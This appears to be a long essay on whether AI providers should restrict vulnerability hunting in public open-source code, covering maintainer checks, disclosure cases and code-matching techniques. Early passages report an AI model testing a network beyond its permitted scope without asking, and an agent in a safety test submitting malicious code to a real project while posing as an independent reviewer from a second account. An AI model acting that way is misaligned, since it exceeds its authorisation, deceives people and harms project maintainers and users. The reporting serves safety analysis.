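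The model can judge whether a test is authorised only if it knows which permissions are genuine. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents, includes a setup in which the software running the agent gives it a list of granted permissions through a channel that outside documents can't alter. The agent's instructions are to refuse anything that needs a permission not on the list, and to disregard any line in a document that imitates the official labels. A forged contract in the user's files would then not give the agent permission to run a test.

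Giving a model a list of permitted targets doesn't guarantee that it will stay within them. *Beyond Automation* (2026), a study of people doing penetration tests with AI models, records a session in which the participant asked for a connectivity test on two permitted sections of a network. The model found a third section and tested that too, without checking with the participant. In another session, the model suggested an out-of-scope network as a next step and the participant selected it. The model treated the selection as authorisation, and continued even after it had identified the network as outside the original scope. A filter on the agent's traffic is therefore still necessary, and users shouldn't be able to widen the owner's limits by selecting an option.

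Judgement is most useful where the written scope is unclear. For example, a contract may cover every subdomain of example.com except staging.example.com, and the agent may then discover internal-staging.example.com. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) proposes that a separate model estimate the probability that each newly found system is in scope. A person would decide cases where the estimate is near the middle, such as 0.55. The design always gives the same answer to the same question, which makes it easier to audit, though that answer can still be wrong.

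Stopping on suspicion will sometimes interrupt honest work, since a hospital's practice copy of its patient portal may look exactly like the live one. A pause while someone at the hospital confirms the target is acceptable in a planned test, and better than the outright refusal that Jones and colleagues recommend for hospitals. But in much vulnerability hunting the user supplies only code, often code that anyone can download, so the model has no live server to inspect and no owner to ask.

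## Should an AI refuse to look for flaws in public open-source code?

Open-source code has no owner in the way a website does. Its authors publish it under a licence that lets anyone read, change and use it, so a stranger who studies it for flaws is doing something the authors have allowed. Hundreds of people may have written parts of one program, and each normally keeps the copyright in their own part. The nearest thing to an owner is a maintainer, who is responsible for the project and has the right to change its official copy.

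The maintainer of an open-source program doesn't control the computers other people run it on, and there may be millions of those computers. PHP, an open-source programming language, runs more than 70% of all websites by some estimates (Krazit, 2026, *How the security community found the PHP flaws*). A serious flaw in PHP can expose a large share of those sites. Their owners have good reason to want the flaw found, but they have no say over PHP's code.

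A website owner who permits a test accepts a risk to their own site. Reading public code on a laptop puts nobody at risk. The danger comes later, if the reader uses a flaw against someone else's copy, and PHP's maintainers can't consent to that on behalf of a hospital in another country that runs PHP. Being a maintainer is at most a sign that a person wants the flaw fixed.

Under the proposed rule, a model should not look for vulnerabilities in publicly available code unless the provider has evidence that the user maintains the project. The model could still explain the code or add a feature. The provider would also need a way to recognise public code when a user pastes it in without naming its source, which is a hard problem. Anthropic wrote something close to this rule into the terms of one product.

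### Proving that a user is a maintainer

Most open-source projects keep their code in a repository, a store of files and their history, on a hosting site such as GitHub. The site records who may change each repository, so a user could log in through GitHub and let the AI provider check whether they have that permission. Anthropic makes a related check for Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code. Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* explains that an owner installs an app on GitHub and chooses which repositories it may read, and that each user's GitHub account must belong to the organisation where the app is installed.

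Having full rights over a repository of private code is reasonable evidence that the user works for the company concerned. It is almost no evidence when the code is public, because anyone can copy PHP into a new GitHub organisation in a minute and have full rights over the copy. The provider would have to ask about rights over the official repository, and know which repository is the official one.

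O'Toole's suggestion of placing a key in the project's files works on any hosting site. The key is the open-source equivalent of a DNS record and, for the same reasons, should name the provider, the purpose and the user's account. But anyone watching a public repository can see from the key that an audit is about to start, and people do watch. Willison (2026), in *51 posts tagged “ai-security-research”*, relays a report from Anil Madhavapeddy, a core maintainer of the OCaml compiler, that probes for one flaw reached a website about ten minutes after developers began discussing the patch in public. A key on the maintainer's profile page would reveal less.

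An outsider might also persuade a busy maintainer to accept a file containing the outsider's key. Something similar happened by accident in July 2026, during a test by the AI Security Institute. An agent running Claude Mythos 5 opened a GitHub account, proposed malicious code to a real project, and used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had found nothing wrong. The attempt failed after a third party spotted the malware, but a harmless-looking text file would attract less suspicion.

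Commit history, Git's record of every change and its author, is weaker evidence. Git accepts whatever name and email address a person types, so the provider would have to rely on cryptographic signatures or on accounts that the hosting site has linked to the changes. Even a genuine record shows only that someone contributed, which could mean correcting one spelling mistake. It may also omit the person who handles the project's security reports, if they have never changed its code.

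The simplest method is attestation, in which the user ticks a box to declare that they are authorised. This stops almost no one who is willing to lie, although a company that signs a contract has more to lose by lying than an anonymous account holder.

None of these methods reveals intent. In 2024 a developer discovered a backdoor in xz Utils, a widely used compression tool. The person who planted it had contributed to the project for about two years and become a maintainer, so they would have passed every check described here. But someone who can put a backdoor into the official copy gains little from an AI model's help in finding accidental flaws, so this is a smaller problem for the rule than it seems.

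### What Anthropic asked customers to promise

Claude Security began as a research preview called Claude Code Security. On the sign-up form, Anthropic limited customers to code that their company owned and had the rights to scan. They could not scan third-party code, except for open-source projects that their company "maintains or actively contributes to". Someone from the company's security team also had to approve its use of the product. This extended the maintainer rule to active contributors, and it relied on customers attesting that they qualified.

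Anthropic's current terms drop that exception. Customers may scan code that they or their company owns, but not third-party code, including open-source projects "other than those included in your company's codebase(s)". Permission to scan an open-source project therefore no longer depends on what the company does for that project.

| Who wants to scan an open-source project | Maintainers-only rule | Claude Code Security preview | Claude Security now |
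|---|---|---|---|
| A company that maintains it | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if it is in the company's codebase |
| A company that contributes but can't approve changes | Refused | Allowed | Allowed if it is in the company's codebase |
| A company that has copied it into a product | Refused | Barred | Allowed |
| A hospital that installs it unchanged | Refused | Barred | Unclear |
| An independent researcher | Refused | Barred | Barred |

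The new wording suits companies better than the old wording did, but it suits volunteers less well. Claude Security requires an Enterprise plan, so a volunteer who maintains a project alone can't use it, whatever the terms say about open source. The wording is also easy to interpret too broadly. A customer who copied PHP into a company repository would pass the GitHub check and could argue that PHP was now part of the codebase.

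### Forks, abandoned projects and a hospital

A fork is a copy of a project that other people develop separately. Some forks are serious projects, such as freenginx, which split from the web server nginx and is among the first participants in a programme to help open-source maintainers, described in OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026). If the maintainer rule accepts the developers of forks, an attacker can qualify by forking the project on GitHub, which takes one click. Excluding forks would stop freenginx's developers from using the AI to check the code they publish.

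A provider could look for signs of a real fork, such as regular releases and a long history of separate changes, but a new fork has none of these. There may soon be many new forks. Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson (2026), in *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, point out that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets manufacturers tight deadlines for reporting and repairing flaws, with steep fines. They expect some companies to fork projects whose maintainers can't keep up.

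Abandoned projects have users but no one who could pass the check. A provider might make an exception for someone who has offered to take over a project and had no reply for 90 days, but an attacker can also make that offer and wait.

A strict rule would cause trouble even for a company checking its own product, because a typical product contains copies of many libraries, which are ready-made pieces of code that other programs use. The model would have to skip those files, although a flaw in a library can let an attacker in as easily as a flaw in the company's own code. It would also miss flaws in how the two interact, for instance where the company's code passes unchecked text to a library that was written to receive only checked text. Anthropic's current terms deal with this sensibly.

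Suppose a hospital runs its patient portal on Drupal, an open-source publishing system written in PHP, and nobody on its staff maintains either project. The preview's terms would have barred the hospital from scanning them. The current terms probably allow it to scan a copy of Drupal that it has adapted, but perhaps not PHP, which it only installs on its server. The hospital could instead prove that it controls the portal's domain and have an agent attack the portal from outside. But an agent testing a Drupal site would normally read Drupal's source code, and the rule would forbid that. The hospital wants PHP's flaws fixed at least as much as PHP's maintainers do, so the rule excludes a user whose interests it is meant to protect.

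### Why public code is an attractive target

An attacker has to steal a bank's private code before studying it, but anyone can download public code for free, run it on their own computer and test exploits for weeks without a victim noticing. An exploit that works in these tests may also work against anyone running the same version with a similar setup.

AI has made it cheap to search open-source code for flaws. In July 2026 the security company Searchlight Cyber found a flaw that let visitors without an account run commands on WordPress sites. It affected hundreds of millions of websites. Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026) reports that the search took about $25 of computing and ten hours of work by GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, and notes that exploit brokers would pay orders of magnitude more for such a flaw. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes a larger search, in which an automated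 system confirmed 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel that let someone with limited rights on a machine gain more, and wrote a patch for each. The search cost about $1,270 per flaw, or $1.2 million in total, which a government or a well-funded criminal group could afford.

Attackers also need less skill than before. Anthropic reported that people without security expertise could use Mythos Preview to find and exploit sophisticated vulnerabilities. Many of the flaws the model found were ten or twenty years old, so human readers had missed them for that long.

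These facts make a fair case for restricting the work, but Searchlight's researchers were outsiders who reported what they found. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) credits Adam Kues with the discovery, and WordPress released a fix on July 17. Under a maintainers-only rule, an AI would have refused both Kues and a criminal with the same $25.

Outsiders' reports can also prompt maintainers to look for more flaws themselves. After an outsider reported problems in Datasette, a tool for publishing data, its developers Simon Willison and Alex Garcia audited the whole project with Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The models helped them find what Willison calls very subtle bugs, and the fixes took almost a week.

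The best practical argument for an AI refusing to look for flaws in public open-source code is the number of reports that volunteer maintainers have to review. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, received about 20 security reports through GitHub in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in a single month in 2026. Aniszczyk and colleagues estimate that each report takes one to eight hours to review, so a month's 40 reports would take one to eight full working weeks. Refusing might spare Craig-Wood much of this work. But Craig-Wood also found that about 75% of the reports contained something worth looking at, so refusing could leave about 30 possible problems a month unreported.

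Large projects face the same trade-off. TechSpot (2026) reports that each Linux release now fixes nearly 2,000 catalogued vulnerabilities, up from roughly 500. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, helped find more than 1,000 critical flaws across several major projects, including Linux. A refusal by American providers would not have affected that work.

### Who found the PHP flaws

The PHP flaws of 2026 are a good test of the rule, because two groups of outsiders found them separately and only one group had the maintainers' agreement beforehand. The flaws let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in.

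Calif's *php2shell* traces part of the problem to 2020, when someone reported that very long variables could make PHP run out of memory and leave temporary files behind. Few people thought it important. Professional auditors found the same fault in 2024, but nobody proved that an attacker could exploit it, so it stayed in the code.

Calif, a security research company, joined Patch the Planet at OpenAI's invitation at the end of July 2026. It chose PHP as a target and asked the PHP Foundation, which pays people to work on the language, to take part. The foundation's Volker Dusch agreed. Within days the researchers had the start of an attack on WordPress, and they later found more reliable variants. They had expected nothing critical, since other laboratories had already audited PHP extensively with AI. Asking about a related flaw from 2004 helped. OpenAI's October *Patch the Planet* statement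 says Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol.

Researchers at Wiz, a security company owned by Google, found the first flaw independently on August 19, using their own software with Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol. They reported both flaws to PHP on August 24. According to Wiz's timeline, PHP acknowledged the reports on September 21 and released the patches on October 21.

The strict rule would have refused both groups, since neither maintains PHP. A more sensible version would let a maintainer vouch for an outsider, just as a client can publish a consultant's verification code in its DNS records. That version would have allowed Calif but not Wiz. The flaws would still have come to light at the start of August, so the PHP case is weaker evidence against a consent rule than it seems.

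PHP was unusually well placed to give consent, though. The PHP Foundation (2026) had announced a security team in May, paid for by a grant from Alpha-Omega, a fund for open-source security. Few volunteer projects have similar resources. Wiz still waited four weeks for an acknowledgement. If it had needed permission before starting, it might have had to wait that long to begin.

The long repair also gave attackers time. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports OpenAI's view that AI found the flaws before attackers did, which fits the known dates. But Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The attacker may have found a flaw independently or heard about it from someone preparing the fix.

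On October 20 the flaws' catalogue numbers began circulating online, without technical details. PHP brought its announcement and release forward. Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit working, which the PHP Foundation says helped others develop their own. Alspach (2026) reports in *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* that the security company WatchTowr saw attempts to exploit both flaws on the day of the release.

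### When several people find the same flaw

Wiz found the flaw 18 days after Calif did. If such repeat discoveries are common, others may already know about a flaw that one AI user has found, and a provider's refusal stops only one of several finders.

Open-source developers argued about this in spring 2026 on oss-security, a public mailing list about vulnerabilities. The discussion began with a question about embargoes, periods when everyone who knows of a flaw keeps it secret while the maintainers prepare a fix. Jeremy Stanley was tempted to assume that anyone could easily repeat a discovery made with a language model, which would make secrecy pointless. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Lang, 2026) offered evidence from Red Hat, which distributes Linux. Several independent groups using language models had reported the same flaw while it was still under embargo.

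In the same discussion, Bachmeyer (2026) concluded that maintainers should refuse embargoes for flaws found with AI and fix them quickly in public. Working in secret takes extra time, during which an attacker with a similar model could be using the flaw. Another participant pointed to maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several DNS servers who seemed to agree.

An account belonging to the company ROI AI objected that publishing reports helps attackers and puts maintainers under pressure, while private reports let maintainers work at their own pace. It had sent about a dozen reports to one large project, and no one had called any of them a duplicate. Bachmeyer replied that many maintainers no longer answer bad AI-generated reports, so their silence proved little. Madhavapeddy's experience with OCaml supports the point that publishing helps attackers, since attackers there reacted to a public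 discussion within minutes.

Whether an AI should refuse depends heavily on how much the flaws outsiders find overlap with those attackers would find. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, outsiders get 100 of them fixed, and an attacker would otherwise have found ten. If everybody finds flaws at random, the fixes would remove about one of the attacker's ten. If similar models tend to find the same flaws first, the fixes might remove most of them. Letting outsiders search therefore does more good when overlap is high, while refusing does more to keep a flaw from attackers when overlap is low, because the flaw may otherwise go undiscovered for years.

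The evidence for high overlap is suggestive but thin. Lang gave no figures. In May, two days before the hacking contest Pwn2Own, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw that OpenAI had found with GPT-5.5. OpenAI says this prompted five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox to withdraw. Several of them had presumably built their attacks on that flaw, or on something the patch also blocked. The PHP case is evidence both for and against high overlap. Two groups found the flaw in the same month, but many earlier AI audits had missed it. Both groups used GPT-5.6 Sol, so a better model may have made it possible for anyone who asked the right question to find the flaw.

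### Narrower rules

A provider could let anyone look for flaws in public code but refuse to write working exploits for people it hasn't checked. This would withhold the part that contributes most to an attack. But maintainers often want the exploit, which they call a proof of concept. It shows that a flaw is real and helps them separate genuine reports from the many that only sound plausible. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which supports projects such as Kubernetes, tells people who report flaws to write and test a full proof of concept, and warns that reports without one will get low priority. It adds that if a model refuses to help, the reporter must write the proof unaided.

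If finders could use AI only to describe flaws, more reports might end like the 2024 audit of PHP.

Withholding exploits would also delay some attackers only briefly, because they could take the flaw's description to another model. In an Anthropic test of 100 exploit-writing tasks, GLM-5.3 gained full control of the target program in 4% of attempts, compared with 6% for Mythos Preview. Earlier models never did. Because GLM-5.3 succeeds so rarely, withholding exploits would still make attackers work harder, but the gap between the two models is small. As a compromise, the provider could build and run the exploit on its own computers, then send it only to the maintainers. The finder would learn that the flaw was real without receiving the exploit.

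That compromise leads to another rule, under which the model would report any flaw to the maintainers before telling the user. This would stop a stranger from keeping a discovery secret. But CNCF asks people not to automate reports, because models produce many that are wrong or trivial. A provider with millions of users could overwhelm a small project in a day, so someone would have to review the findings first. In Patch the Planet, engineers from the security company Trail of Bits checked every issue by hand before a maintainer saw it, and OpenAI says the models had produced many false alarms.

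The rule would also need a deadline, since some maintainers never reply. Someone would also have to decide who else should be told early. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes a plan that OpenAI drew from the PHP response. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw and test a fix. Organisations that can protect others then get advance notice, governments join, and more parties are told before the patch comes out. Maintainers make the final decision on who is told early. OpenAI would favour organisations that protect other people's systems, need time to act and can keep the flaw secret. Our hospital would probably be told late, though its hosting company might be told early. Each additional party told early also makes a leak more likely.

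A third option is to give maintainers access to the strongest models before everyone else, so they can find and fix flaws first. This doesn't require a provider to recognise code or refuse anyone permanently. It also answers a complaint from Aniszczyk and colleagues that most open-source developers lack access to the tools others use to find flaws in their work. Madhavapeddy, for example, wanted to demonstrate how quickly an agent could find a flaw from a hint. Claude Fable, which Anthropic restricts in this kind of work, refused to help, so Madhavapeddy switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model.

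OpenAI's approach has moved in this direction. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that approved organisations had mainly used OpenAI's cyber models on systems they owned or had permission to test. In June, OpenAI began letting security companies use a model on their customers' behalf, and launched Patch the Planet, a programme for open-source projects. Each project first agrees with the engineers on what help it needs. Participants get a ChatGPT subscription, credits for running models, and possible access to OpenAI's code-scanning tool. Trail of Bits offers selected maintainers a week of an engineer's time, including patches. By the June announcement, its engineers had worked on 19 projects, identified hundreds of security issues and had dozens of patches accepted.

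Nineteen projects is a small number, and the first participants include some of the best-known open-source projects, such as Python and the download tool cURL. CNCF warns its own maintainers that not every project will get access to restricted models. A small library used in thousands of products may matter just as much, but its maintainer is less likely to apply or to have time to deal with the results. The head start also has to be long enough to be useful. PHP needed 81 days to get from Calif's first discovery to the patch, with a paid security team and help from OpenAI, Wiz and Cloudflare. Every website's operator then still had to install the patch.

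## How could a provider recognise code that it has been told to protect?

A provider can refuse to look for flaws in PHP, or first ask for proof that the user maintains it, only if it recognises that the code in a request comes from PHP. The same applies to private code that a bank has registered. Users often don't say where their code comes from, and they may paste only part of a file or a version they have edited.

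The provider could start by storing a cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, of every protected file and comparing these hashes with the hash of each file a user submits. Different files practically never share a hash, so a match would reliably show that the user had submitted a protected file.

Even the smallest change prevents a match. Farid demonstrates this in *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* with MD5, an older hash function. The hash of the article's title begins 7b2cc72c. Changing the "A" in "An" to lowercase gives a hash that begins 6df033f2. Adding a space or comment to code has the same effect. A user who copies one function out of a file also defeats the check, probably without meaning to.

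### Fingerprints that survive a change

A perceptual fingerprint changes only slightly when the content changes slightly. The best-known example is PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and Farid developed in 2009. Online services use it to detect known images of child sexual abuse. Microsoft has never published the exact method, but Farid explains the principle with a simpler version. Software resizes an image to 300 by 300 pixels, divides it into 36 squares and records the average red, green and blue in each, which gives 108 numbers. Saving the image at a lower quality changes those numbers only a little. The software treats the numbers as coordinates, measures the distance between two images, and reports a match if the distance is below a threshold.

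A higher threshold finds more altered copies but also matches more unrelated images. The European Commission has put PhotoDNA's false-match rate at no more than 1 in 50 billion. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, trace that figure to a 2019 report by Farid that doesn't explain it. They found different-looking images with close fingerprints after computing about 25,000 to 131,000 fingerprints, depending on the threshold. If the official rate refers to pairs of images, these matches appeared sooner than it suggests, since 25,000 images make roughly 310 million pairs. An AI provider should measure false matches on the code its users send.

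Steinebach (2024) found that PhotoDNA also performs poorly on cropped images, and pasting one function from a file is like cropping. Code needs a different approach in any case, because it has no equivalent of a slightly darker pixel. In *Winnowing*, Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken argue that for text and programs it is enough to remove unimportant differences and then look for exact matches between short pieces of what is left. A code fingerprint is therefore usually a set of many values, most of which stay the same after a small edit.

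### What counts as similar code

Researchers call similar pieces of code clones, and sort them into four types by how much has changed. Suppose the original counts banned visitors in a website's log:

```
blocked = 0
for visitor in log:
    if visitor.banned:
        blocked = blocked + 1
```

| Clone type | What may differ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Spacing, layout and comments | Someone adds a comment explaining the loop |
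| 2 | Names and fixed values too | `blocked` becomes `n` and `visitor` becomes `x` |
| 3 | Some of the statements too | A new line prints each banned visitor's name |
| 4 | Everything except the behaviour | `blocked = sum(v.banned for v in log)` |

According to *Evaluating Small-Scale Code Models for Code Clone Detection* (2025), traditional methods do well on the first three types and struggle with the fourth. However, Chochlov, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) say in *Selecting and Combining Large Language Models for Scalable Code Clone Detection* that results start to worsen at type 3. That type ranges from copies that are over 90% alike to copies that share less than half their text.

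An AI provider has less reason than a teacher to worry about type 4. A flaw is usually a mistake in particular statements, and it tends to remain when someone renames the variables or adds a line. A programmer who writes the same function from scratch may not repeat the mistake, and the new function isn't the protected project's code. Recognising the first three types would therefore meet most of the provider's needs, unless someone deliberately rewrites code to hide it.

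### Winnowing step by step

Winnowing, Schleimer and colleagues' method, detects the first two types well and often detects the third. It is the basis of MOSS, a service that has checked programming homework for plagiarism since 1997.

The software first normalises the code. It splits the text into tokens, the smallest meaningful units, such as a name, a number or a bracket. It drops comments and spacing and replaces every variable name with the same letter, so `blocked = blocked + 1` and `n = n + 1` both become `V = V + 1`. This also makes some unrelated lines identical, but Schleimer and colleagues found that it worked as well as tracking which name was which, provided they made the fragments in the next step one unit longer.

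Next, the software cuts the code into overlapping fragments of k tokens, each starting one token after the last, and hashes each fragment to a number. MOSS's original version counts characters instead of tokens, but the method is the same. The system can't find matches shorter than k, so k should be large enough that unrelated programs rarely share a fragment by chance.

Storing every hash would take too much space, so the software keeps only some. Keeping every tenth hash fails because one new token at the top of a file shifts all the positions. Keeping only hashes that divide evenly by some number solves that problem but leaves gaps. In a test on 500,000 web pages, Schleimer and colleagues found a stretch of nearly 30,000 characters in which this rule selected no hashes.

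Winnowing instead slides a window of w hashes along the sequence and keeps the smallest hash in each window, or the rightmost of these if there is a tie. Suppose w is 4 and the hashes begin 77, 74, 42, 17, 98, 50. The first window holds 77, 74, 42 and 17, so the software keeps 17. The next two windows contain the same 17, so they add nothing. The full example has 17 hashes, and the software keeps five of them.

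This rule guarantees that two programs sharing a run of w + k − 1 tokens will also share a fingerprint. The run contains exactly w fragments, which fill one window. That window holds the same hashes in both programs, so the software keeps the same smallest one. With k = 25 and w = 36, any shared run of 60 tokens produces a common fingerprint.

When a window of w hashes moves along by one, its old and new positions together cover w + 1 hashes. The software stores a new fingerprint only if the smallest of these is at one end, which for random hashes happens with probability 2/(w + 1). With w = 36, the software stores only about 5% of the hashes.

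The guarantee applies only to unbroken runs of tokens. In this example, changing one token alters up to 25 fragments, so after an edit in the middle of a 60-token run, a match is no longer certain, though the two versions will often still share a fingerprint.

### Syntax trees and embeddings

Another method compares the structure of the code. A program called a parser turns code into a syntax tree. The counting loop above would become a branch containing a condition, which itself contains an addition. The software ignores names and looks for branches that two trees share. Adding a print statement changes the tree around it but leaves the condition and the addition recognisable. However, each programming language needs its own parser, and an excerpt that starts halfway through a function may not form a valid tree.

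Learned embeddings are more flexible. Developers train a neural network to convert pieces of code into long lists of numbers, so that related pieces get similar lists. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, trained such a network on pairs of a 60-token fragment and its complete source. In half of the pairs, they replaced some frequently used names with random strings. Their full system uses the embedding to pick the 100 most likely sources from a collection, then ranks those by winnowing.

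They tested it on 100,000 pieces of code, again renaming half the time. In the table, a score of 100 means the true source always ranked first, and a score of 50 is what a system would get if the true source always ranked second.

| Fragment | Average lines | Winnowing alone | Embedding alone | Embedding, then winnowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 1.5 | 20.4 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| 30 tokens | 3.7 | 68.3 | 53.8 | 68.9 |
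| 60 tokens | 6.5 | 84.2 | 81.2 | 89.6 |
| 120 tokens | 11.4 | 91.3 | 90.5 | 95.4 |
| 480 tokens | 30.6 | 97.8 | 98.8 | 99.3 |

Six or seven lines of code are usually enough to identify, but one or two are too few. The combined system's average score fell only from 72.6 to 68.6 when the chance of replacing each frequent name rose from 10% to 60%. A method that looks for long exact matches did much worse on renamed code, scoring 44.3 at 60 tokens, because every new name breaks the match.

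These results overstate how well the system would work as a security check, though, because every test fragment had a true source in the collection. The test measured how well the system ranked sources, but not how often it would wrongly match code from elsewhere. Most of what a provider's users send would have no source in the collection.

Chochlov and colleagues give a better idea of how common false matches are. They ran embedding models on a large commercial codebase and checked the pairs that the models reported as clones. The best single model reported roughly 1,390 pairs, of which 552 were real clones, so its precision (the share of reports that are correct) was 39.7%. The best combination of two models reached 46.9%. Embeddings are therefore good for shortlisting possible matches, but a provider shouldn't refuse anyone because of an embedding match alone.

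A language model could check the shortlist. Gurioli and colleagues asked one to rate, from 1 to 5, how clearly a fragment derived from a suggested source. For 60-token fragments, true sources averaged 4.47 and the system's wrong suggestions averaged 2.20. Three models gave the same rating only 44% of the time, but their ratings were within a point of one another 83% of the time.

### A small excerpt from a large project

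The provider also has to decide how much overlap counts as a match. Broder, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, defines two measures. If S(A) is the set of fragments in text A, then:

```
resemblance of A and B  =  |S(A) ∩ S(B)| / |S(A) ∪ S(B)|
containment of A in B   =  |S(A) ∩ S(B)| / |S(A)|
```

The resemblance of two texts, A and B, is the number of fragments they share divided by the number that appear in either. The containment of A in B is the proportion of A's fragments that also appear in B.

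Suppose a user pastes a function with 500 fragments, all of them from a project with a million. The resemblance is 500 divided by 1,000,000, or 0.0005, which looks like no match, but the containment, the share of the function's fragments found in the project, is 1. If the user had changed 100 of the fragments, containment would still be 0.8. Containment is therefore the right measure for an excerpt. The provider should calculate it for each function separately, because adding 2,000 fragments of the user's own code around the same 500 would lower it to 0.2.

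Estimating containment (how much of one document appears in another) takes a larger sample than estimating resemblance (how similar two documents are overall). Broder shows that 100 or 200 sampled fragments per document are enough to estimate resemblance for documents of any length. But if a project has a million fragments and the function being looked for has 500, a sample of 200 from the project would most likely include none of the function's fragments. The sample has to grow with the project, as it does in winnowing, which keeps fingerprints from every part of the code.

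### Searching a large collection

A provider can't compare each request with every protected file in turn. At a million comparisons a second, the speed assumed in a Stanford lecture by Leskovec (2025), checking one file against ten billion others would take nearly three hours. MOSS avoids this by keeping an index of every place where each fingerprint occurs, like the index at the back of a book. It then looks up only the fingerprints in the user's excerpt.

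Another shortcut, locality-sensitive hashing, sorts texts into groups so that similar ones are likely to end up together, then compares only texts in the same group. The textbook chapter *Finding Similar Items* introduces it through minhashing, which puts all possible fragments in a random order and records the first one that each text contains. For two texts with resemblance s, the recorded fragments match with probability s, because the first fragment to turn up in either text is equally likely to be any of their fragments, and the records match exactly when both texts contain it.

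Repeating this with 100 random orders gives each text a signature of 100 values. The provider can divide the signature into 20 bands of five values, and flag two texts for a full comparison if they agree on all five values in at least one band. A given band agrees with probability s^5, so all 20 bands fail to agree with probability (1 − s^5)^20. The chance of flagging the pair is therefore:

```
1 − (1 − s^5)^20
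```

Castillo, in *Locality-Sensitive Hashing (LSH)*, points out that using only 15 bands would reduce false matches but miss more real ones. The same formula with 15 in place of 20 shows by how much:

| Resemblance | Chance of flagging, 20 bands | Chance of flagging, 15 bands |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.9996 | 0.997 |

Reducing the number of bands to 15 raises the misses among pairs with a resemblance of 0.8 from about one in 2,800 to one in 390.

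This shortcut works badly for excerpts because it relies on resemblance. A function that makes up a tenth of a file has a resemblance to the file of at most 0.1, and 20 bands would flag that pair about once in 5,000 times. A provider using this method would have to index functions, or pieces of about that size, instead of whole files.

### Tools that already match code

GitHub runs a check on a much larger scale than any of these experiments, so speed and size are not serious obstacles. When its coding assistant, Copilot, suggests code, GitHub compares the suggestion and the surrounding code, about 150 characters, with an index of all the public repositories on its site. When it introduced the feature, GitHub said the index had to cover billions of files and return an answer within 10 to 20 milliseconds.

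GitHub's check examines code that the model writes, to help users respect the licences of other people's code. It doesn't examine code that users have written themselves, as a vulnerability check would have to. GitHub also doesn't claim in its documentation that the check can recognise code whose variables have been renamed, so the feature is better evidence that a provider could find exact copies than that it could find altered ones.

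Other tools can recognise altered code, but on a smaller scale. Trail of Bits' *Detecting code copying at scale with Vendetect* describes a free program that applies winnowing to tokens. In about ten seconds on a laptop, it showed that Glass, a start-up's product, contained code copied extensively from an open-source project, although someone had removed the comments and changed the layout. Vendetect can also search a project's history for the version that was copied. But it compares two named repositories, and a provider wouldn't know in advance which project to compare with. *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?* (2025) notes that companies such as Black Duck and open-source tools such as FOSSology have long traced where code comes from to check licences.

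Nobody seems to have demonstrated a search through billions of files that also tolerates edits. Gurioli and colleagues estimate that their embedding search would take milliseconds with 100 billion pieces of code, but they measured its accuracy on 100,000.

### False alarms

Even an accurate check would produce mostly false alarms if improper requests were rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a provider receives a million requests, of which 2,000 are improper attempts to find flaws in protected code. The check catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others. That makes 1,900 correct flags and 9,980 false alarms, so only 16% of the flagged requests are improper.

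Catching all 2,000 improper requests would raise precision only to 17%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 66%. The provider should therefore put most of its effort into avoiding false alarms and, when it finds a match, ask for proof of permission before it considers closing an account.

Better matching may not reduce false alarms much, because many of them would come from code that does match something on the protected list. Trail of Bits says it constantly finds copied code in its security assessments, including entire open-source libraries in private products with the copyright notices removed. If PHP or a popular encryption library is on the list, a company whose product contains a copy will set off the alarm when it asks a model to check that product.

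Short, common pieces of code cause more innocent matches, and a match with them doesn't identify a project. GitHub found that when a Copilot suggestion matches public code, the same code often appears in dozens or hundreds of repositories. GitHub's *Find matching code* gives a sample log in which FizzBuzz, a standard beginner's exercise, matches files in repositories with different owners and licences.

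A bank's private code may include public code, such as the encryption library OpenSSL. If the provider registered all of it, code from everyone else who uses OpenSSL would match the bank's. The provider could partly solve this by first removing every fragment that also appears in public code. MOSS does something similar with code that teachers hand out for students to build on. It fingerprints that code separately and discards any match with it.

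Discarding too many common fragments weakens the check. Gurioli and colleagues normally ignore fragments that occur in more than 0.5% of files. When they lowered that threshold to 0.1%, their system's average score fell from 71.8 to 32.5.

The approach also fails when the public library is the protected code. In that case, the provider could measure how much of the user's code matches the library. If a tenth of a large product comes from PHP, the user is probably checking the product. If almost all the code in a session is PHP, the user is more likely to be looking for flaws in PHP. But a hospital checking the unmodified copy of PHP it runs would look the same as an attacker.

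### When an agent reads the code

A coding agent rarely receives a whole project at once. It might search for a word, open 40 lines of one file, then follow a function call into another. The program that runs the agent sends each result to the model as text. If the model is hosted, that text passes through the provider's computers, where the provider would check it for protected code.

Forty lines of code are plenty for a match, but a search result may contain only one line from each of 20 files. The provider would need to count the fingerprints that match each protected project across a session, and act once the count passes a limit. Winnowing suits this because it chooses each fingerprint using only the contents of the window. Every fingerprint from an unaltered excerpt is also a fingerprint of the full file, so the provider can add up matches from separate excerpts. Only a few fingerprints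 near the ends of each excerpt are lost.

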